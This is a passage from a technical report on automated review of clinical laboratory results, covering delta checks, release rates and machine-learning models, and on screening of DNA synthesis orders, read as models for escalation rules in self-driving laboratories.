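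Once the software holds a result, a specialist also reviews any repeat of that test, even if the new value looks normal. An automated laboratory could apply the same rule to proposals that its software has refused as hazardous.

### Comparing a result with the patient's previous one

The delta check compares a new result with the same patient's previous one. According to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed it in 1974 to find misidentified specimens, and the basic principle has changed little since.

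In Çinpolat's laboratory, the software holds a result if it differs from one in the past 90 days by more than

1.96 × √2 × √(a² + w²)

where a is the variation in the measurement and w is the normal variation within one person, both in per cent. The √2 is there because both results vary, and the 1.96 sets the limit so that about 95% of unchanged patients stay within it. The limit is 5% for sodium, which the body keeps steady, 17.9% for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, and 95.1% for C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation. If a patient's creatinine goes from 80 to 90 units, an increase of 12.5%, the result passes. If it goes to 96, an increase of 20%, a specialist has to look at it.

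The other 5% of unchanged patients trigger false alarms by design, and the chance of a false alarm rises with the number of tests. An unchanged patient with ten repeated tests would have a 40% chance of breaking at least one delta limit if the tests varied independently. The Croatian guidance therefore recommends delta checks only for frequently ordered tests with a low index of individuality. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, an earlier set of Croatian recommendations, defines this index as the variation within one person divided by the variation between people. When the index is low, swapping two patients' samples tends to produce a change well beyond either person's normal variation.

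The share of results held for review also depends on whether the limit on change is relative or absolute. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* compares the two for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. A relative limit of 8.5% held 1.2% of results, while an absolute limit of 0.5 held 4.6%. A rise from 8.0 to 8.6, for instance, is a change of 7.5%, which is within the relative limit, but the difference of 0.6 exceeds the absolute limit.

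Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, set their limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the changes between consecutive results in past records. Limits set this way flag one in ten of the changes used to set them, no matter how few of those are errors. They then tested the limits on 43 reports that they knew to be wrong. An automated laboratory could keep a similar file of its own bad proposals and test every new version of its escalation rule on them.

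A change beyond the delta limit can mean that someone mixed up the samples or that the patient's condition has changed. Specialists are not especially good at telling the difference. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* puts the rate of mix-ups at about one sample in 1,000, probably an underestimate, and reports that both delta checks and human validation have limited success in detecting them.

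*Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)*, a review, describes a study in which researchers altered half of a set of results to imitate mix-ups. The best expert scored 0.73 at detecting them and a statistical program scored 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both had results from only two kinds of test. According to *Clinlabomics*, a model that combined a patient's routine chemistry results scored 0.97 on simulated mix-ups, considerably better than delta checks on single tests.

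The example laboratory's reviewers catch 90% of the bad proposals they see. These results suggest that 90% is too high for errors that produce a plausible number, such as two swapped samples, and that software comparing many measurements at once may catch them better than reviewers do.

### Release rates and time saved

Published release rates vary with the test and the patients. Besides Çinpolat's hospital, the records include thyroid tests in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* and blood counts at a Thai hospital. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026) used the blood counts to compare fixed rules with trained models in *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*.

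| Record | Volume | Released without review | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Çinpolat, chemistry and hormones | About 270,000 tests a month | 71% of tests, 21% of tubes | Not calculated | Not calculated |
| *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* | 57,488 specimens | 75% | None in 151 released results from an earlier trial | Up to 9.4% of 381 held specimens |
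| *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* | 47,887 samples | 79–84%, depending on the rules | No figure | No figure |
| Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol, fixed rules | 12,641 blood counts | 35% | 11% of results needing review | 54% of acceptable results |

The gap between the release rates for tests and tubes in Çinpolat's figures has the same cause as the slower batches in the throughput calculation. If each test has a 71% chance of release and the chances are independent, a tube with five tests has an 18% chance of being released without human review. Çinpolat attributes the gap to large panels of tests on a single tube, some of them unnecessary.

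Autoverification saved less time than the 71% might suggest. The median time from accepting a sample to verifying the result fell from 47 to 41 minutes for emergency tests and from 80 to 68 minutes for routine ones. The share of emergency results that missed the 75-minute target fell from 16.9% to 14.2%. Turnaround time includes the measurement itself, which faster review cannot shorten. Çinpolat compared two equivalent months with similar staffing, equipment and test volumes, but had no parallel group without the software, so other changes could account for part of the difference.

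Many of the held results came from patients who were ill. The software released 97.7% of LDL cholesterol results but only 47.9% of glucose results, because the laboratory often did not know whether the patient had eaten. It released only 23.5% of results for proBNP, a test that doctors order for selected groups of patients. In intensive care, a patient's C-reactive protein can stay high for days, and the software held every high result even when the level had hardly changed. Çinpolat suggests a rule that would release stable abnormal results. The equivalent for a novelty trigger is to let a chemist approve a range of unfamiliar conditions at once.

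### What the error counts leave uncertain

The thyroid record is one of the few with a direct check for missed errors. During a trial, two senior technologists reviewed 151 of the 4,540 results that the software had passed and found nothing wrong. By the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, the 43,224 specimens released in the following three months would have included about 860 errors.

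The sample was also too small to provide evidence about mix-ups. At a rate of one mix-up per 1,000 results, 151 results would contain an average of 0.15 mix-ups, and a technologist might not recognise one if the thyroid result looked plausible.

In the trial, a one-in-ten sample of the held specimens contained no false alarms. After the launch, 36 of 381 sampled holds (9.4%) were counted as false alarms because the only reason for them was a thyroid value outside its preset limit. The other 345 needed a repeat test or further review of the patient's records. Some of the 36 may also have deserved review, so 9.4% is best read as an upper estimate of the unnecessary holds in that sample.

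In the HbA1c record, experienced operators examined the samples that one version of the system had held. The paper describes these samples as correctly identified, but also notes that each had triggered a rule, which is true of any held sample. This confirms that the software applied its rules properly, but not that a person needed to see the samples.

### Machine learning in place of fixed rules

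The Thai blood counts offer a better test, because the researchers had manual cell counts to compare with the machine's. They classed a result as needing review if it involved immature or atypical cells or clumped platelets, or if the two counts differed by more than set tolerances. Of 63,201 results from 2024, 30.9% met this definition.

The researchers trained three kinds of model on 80% of the results and tested them on the rest. XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before, performed best. Its inputs included the instrument's warning flags and internal measurements that the laboratory never reports to doctors. They set it to catch either 95% or 97.5% of the results that needed review. The published rates correspond to these counts for the 12,641 test results.

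| | Fixed rules | XGBoost at 95% | XGBoost at 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held for review | 8,232 | 5,333 | 6,523 |
| Needed review and held | 3,476 | 3,714 | 3,811 |
| False alarms | 4,756 | 1,619 | 2,712 |
| Missed | 432 | 194 | 97 |

At the 95% setting, the model more than halved the misses and cut false alarms by two-thirds. Tightening the setting to 97.5% caught another 97 results but required 1,190 more reviews, or about 12 for each additional result caught. That is worth doing if missing a result is worse than doing 12 more reviews.

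These figures probably overstate the model's performance slightly. Its measured sensitivities, 95.04% and 97.52%, are so close to the targets that the researchers may have chosen the cut-offs using the test results themselves, so sensitivity on new samples could be slightly lower. The comparison also depends on how good the hospital's fixed rules were, and they were easy to beat because they held 54% of acceptable results.

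The count of misses gives every error the same weight. Nearly all of the 19,540 results that needed review involved a discrepancy in the white-cell count, while only 358 involved blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. A model could catch 95% of the results overall and still miss much more than 5% of those 358.

The model did not include a delta check because it could not handle the many patients whose earlier results were missing. Its three most influential inputs were the instrument's own white-cell flags. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from combining existing warnings more sensibly. Most automated laboratories also record error codes and sensor readings that their escalation rules could use.

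### Validating and retuning the rules

Laboratories usually test rules in stages before letting them release any results. The thyroid laboratory began with 503 simulated cases, and the software held 307 of them, each with the expected alert. Çinpolat's laboratory used invented results on either side of every limit, then real samples with known problems. When it had no suitable sample, it added an interfering substance to another sample.

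The next stage is to run the software alongside people without letting it act. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* describes a version for blood-clotting tests that ran on separate computers and sent nothing to the hospital, while a technologist and a specialist still reviewed every case. Çinpolat's laboratory added a column beside each result showing whether the software would have released it and, if not, which rule the result broke. Specialists used this column for about six months, on some 1.3 million test results.

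This led the laboratory to tighten some rules and loosen others. It had originally widened the limits for sodium and other electrolytes, but reviewers noticed that small disturbances, such as unstable voltage, were shifting some results without triggering the delta check. The software was passing these results, so the laboratory narrowed the limits. It also stopped holding certain results below the instrument's measuring range for review when they matched the patient's earlier values, because specialists always approved them.

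Çinpolat could not calculate how often the software wrongly released or held a result, because the laboratory had not recorded a separate human decision for every sample. In a self-driving laboratory, blind audits of a random sample of experiments would supply such decisions.

Those decisions would still be an imperfect standard. In *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues (2022) evaluated rules on more than three million results and used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. According to Çinpolat, agreement between the rules and seven independent reviewers ranged from minimal to moderate. When reviewers differ that much, the number of false alarms depends partly on who reviews, so a laboratory should have at least two people judge the same sample of proposals.

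Jin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, criticised manual validation as slow and subjective and built software that validates results continuously. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* describes how a hospital retuned a system that dated from 2012 and had 359 rules for 60 tests. Trained models also need retuning, because they gradually become less accurate as patients and instruments change.

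Counting the results held by each rule shows where retuning would help most. In the HbA1c system with the highest release rate, one group of logical rules held 14.15% of results for review and all other rules combined held about 2%, so adjusting the delta limit would have barely changed the workload.

### How DNA synthesis companies screen orders

DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order and check for misuse before making it. *Screening State of Play*, which draws on 18 interviews with providers and other people in the field, describes two checks. The company verifies who the customer is and whether a trusted organisation with a legitimate use for DNA backs them. It also compares the ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens.

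If the closest match is a sequence of concern, the order goes to a human reviewer. The company then contacts the customer to confirm the purpose, the biosafety arrangements and any export licence, and fills or cancels the order. This process resembles the three tiers of run, hold and refuse.

In published accounts, the main burden of screening DNA orders is following up on flags. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* reports that companies flag about 5% of orders and that one flag can take several hours, because an expert has to judge the sequence and someone has to check the customer. At that rate, a company that receives 1,000 orders a day would flag 50. If each flag took three hours, the follow-up would take 150 hours of work a day, or about 19 full-time reviewers. Large companies can handle this workload more easily than small ones.

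*Safety by design* adds that the price of DNA has fallen while the cost of screening has not, so review takes a growing share of the revenue from each order. It suggests reducing false alarms or sending the follow-up to specialised firms.

### Flags, false alarms and legitimate customers

SecureDNA, a free automated screening system, has a much lower flag rate. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026) tested it on more than 150,000 sequences that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made for customers. The software looks for short stretches of sequence that occur in controlled organisms but not in harmless ones. It uses encryption to hide the customer's order from the screening service.

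About 96% of the sequences had no match. Another 0.85% matched a controlled organism or a human virus closely enough to trigger a response. The system would have refused 0.27% and raised an alert for the rest of that group, mostly for human viruses that are not controlled.

This is well below 5%, but the two figures measure different things. Baum and colleagues counted individual sequences, and a customer may order several at once. If each sequence has a 0.85% chance of being flagged, an order for six has a 5% chance of containing at least one flagged sequence. A company that held the whole order whenever one sequence was flagged would therefore hold 5% of six-sequence orders.

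Thirty of the sequences that SecureDNA would have refused, or about 7%, were false alarms. All came from related virus strains or laboratory mutants missing from the main public database. Baum and colleagues estimate that the system would wrongly refuse about four sequences a day worldwide, compared with about 50 legitimate requests for controlled sequences.

However, a correct match can come from a legitimate customer, such as a vaccine laboratory ordering part of a controlled virus. The 7% therefore measures how often the software misidentified a sequence. The share of flags that turn out to be harmless once someone has checked the customer must be far higher, given that Baum and colleagues expect dozens of legitimate requests a day.

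The developers report that their own system missed no controlled sequences in this test. They ran the test themselves, and the manual checks they describe covered the sequences with matches, so verification bias could have hidden some misses. Researchers have also shown that determined buyers can get around current screening, and counts from ordinary orders would not reveal this.

Agreement between screening tools remains hard to judge. In 2023, *Safety by design* noted that the tools had no widely available standard benchmarks. They may also work from different lists, because countries disagree about which sequences need control. Until several tools screen the same orders, nobody can tell whether a tool with a lower flag rate is more precise or uses a shorter list.

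### Approving a laboratory in advance

Companies could avoid much of the follow-up if they knew which customers already had permission. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that some commenters on the government's 2010 guidance proposed a list of approved customers. Officials rejected the proposal because companies would have had to share their customer lists and update them constantly.

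SecureDNA lets a laboratory hold a digital exemption for the organisms or genes it works with. A researcher names them, and the laboratory's biosafety officer signs the exemption. Members of the laboratory can then order those sequences for delivery to its registered address without a new review each time. They must prove their identity with a security key or a one-time code, and each exempt order triggers a notice to the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact.

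The exemption works like the campaign approval in Toronto, but it limits the material, the people and the place instead of the number of injections. A chemistry laboratory could similarly approve a hazardous reagent for named users and one fume hood, with a notice to the safety officer at each use. But an exemption allows a laboratory to have a material, not to use it in every way, so someone still has to assess the experiment.

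### Screening rules in the United States and elsewhere

DNA synthesis companies began screening orders voluntarily. The leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Its members handle an estimated 80% of DNA synthesis worldwide. Writing as the head of a synthesis business that screens its orders, Gammack complains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that companies that skip the checks can win customers from those that screen.

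In 2024, the US government made screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of federal research funding, but an executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework. The replacement came on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

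The policy takes full effect in October 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening software, which could finally allow a fair comparison between tools. New benchtop machines will have to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and for up to five years.

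王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that several biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but pointed to gaps. The policy does not cover privately funded buyers or the many benchtop machines already in use, and NIST has no guaranteed money for its new duties. Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's developers, expects institutions' biosafety officers to have a very large amount of extra work. If they fall behind, pre-approved exemptions would wait in a queue, as flagged orders do.

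Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole US market, and California is considering its own bill. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that US requirements could spread screening abroad without a treaty because foreign suppliers want access to American customers.

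### How well the comparison fits experiments

A hospital laboratory checks a result after the measurement, when it can often still repeat the test from the same tube or send the doctor a correction. A check after an experiment cannot restore a rare sample that was used up or undo a fire. The closest equivalent in a self-driving laboratory is therefore the review of data before the planning software learns from it. A clot flag or a delta check helps keep a bad result from affecting the next decision, much as ScatterLab's ten-second check on finished runs does.

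The difference is smaller for cheap runs. If a laboratory can repeat a failed light-absorption reading for a few cents, releasing it without review is much like releasing a cholesterol result without review. Hospitals do not treat every result as correctable either. A doctor may act on a wrong potassium value within minutes, and a person always reviews critical values before release, however busy the laboratory is.

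DNA screening is closer to the review of proposed experiments because it happens before anyone makes the product. But it looks for known sequences and illegitimate buyers, whereas a laboratory that makes new compounds would often make compounds that are not on any list of known hazards. SecureDNA's low flag rate is therefore a poor guide to how many chemistry proposals a hazard check would hold for review.

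Clinical laboratories can also tune their rules more easily because they repeat the same tests so often. Çinpolat's laboratory runs about 60 kinds of test and does more than 4,000 of each in an average month. At 200 runs a day, the example laboratory would need nearly 18 years to collect 1.3 million results, the number used to validate those rules. Its proposals would have changed many times by then, because an optimiser moves towards new conditions as it learns. Limits based on last month's experiments may therefore hold nearly all of this month's for review.

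Some parts of a campaign do repeat, such as a control reaction run every day. For these, a laboratory can use the delta-check formula, replacing the variation within a patient with the variation between preparations. With 2% variation in the measurement and 3% in the preparation, the limit is about 10%. A control yield that fell from 70% to 62%, a relative drop of 11%, would stop the campaign until someone had looked at it. About one in 20 healthy controls would also stop it, which is tolerable if the check catches a contaminated reagent before it spoils a week of runs.

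The clinical escalation rates in these records range from about 16% to 65%, compared with 6.7% in the example laboratory. If that laboratory held a quarter of its proposals, as the thyroid system does with its specimens, it would send 50 a day to a reviewer who can examine 48. A specialist may need only moments to approve a blood result, while a chemist needs several minutes to judge a synthesis, so a rate that is workable in a hospital could severely slow a self-driving laboratory.
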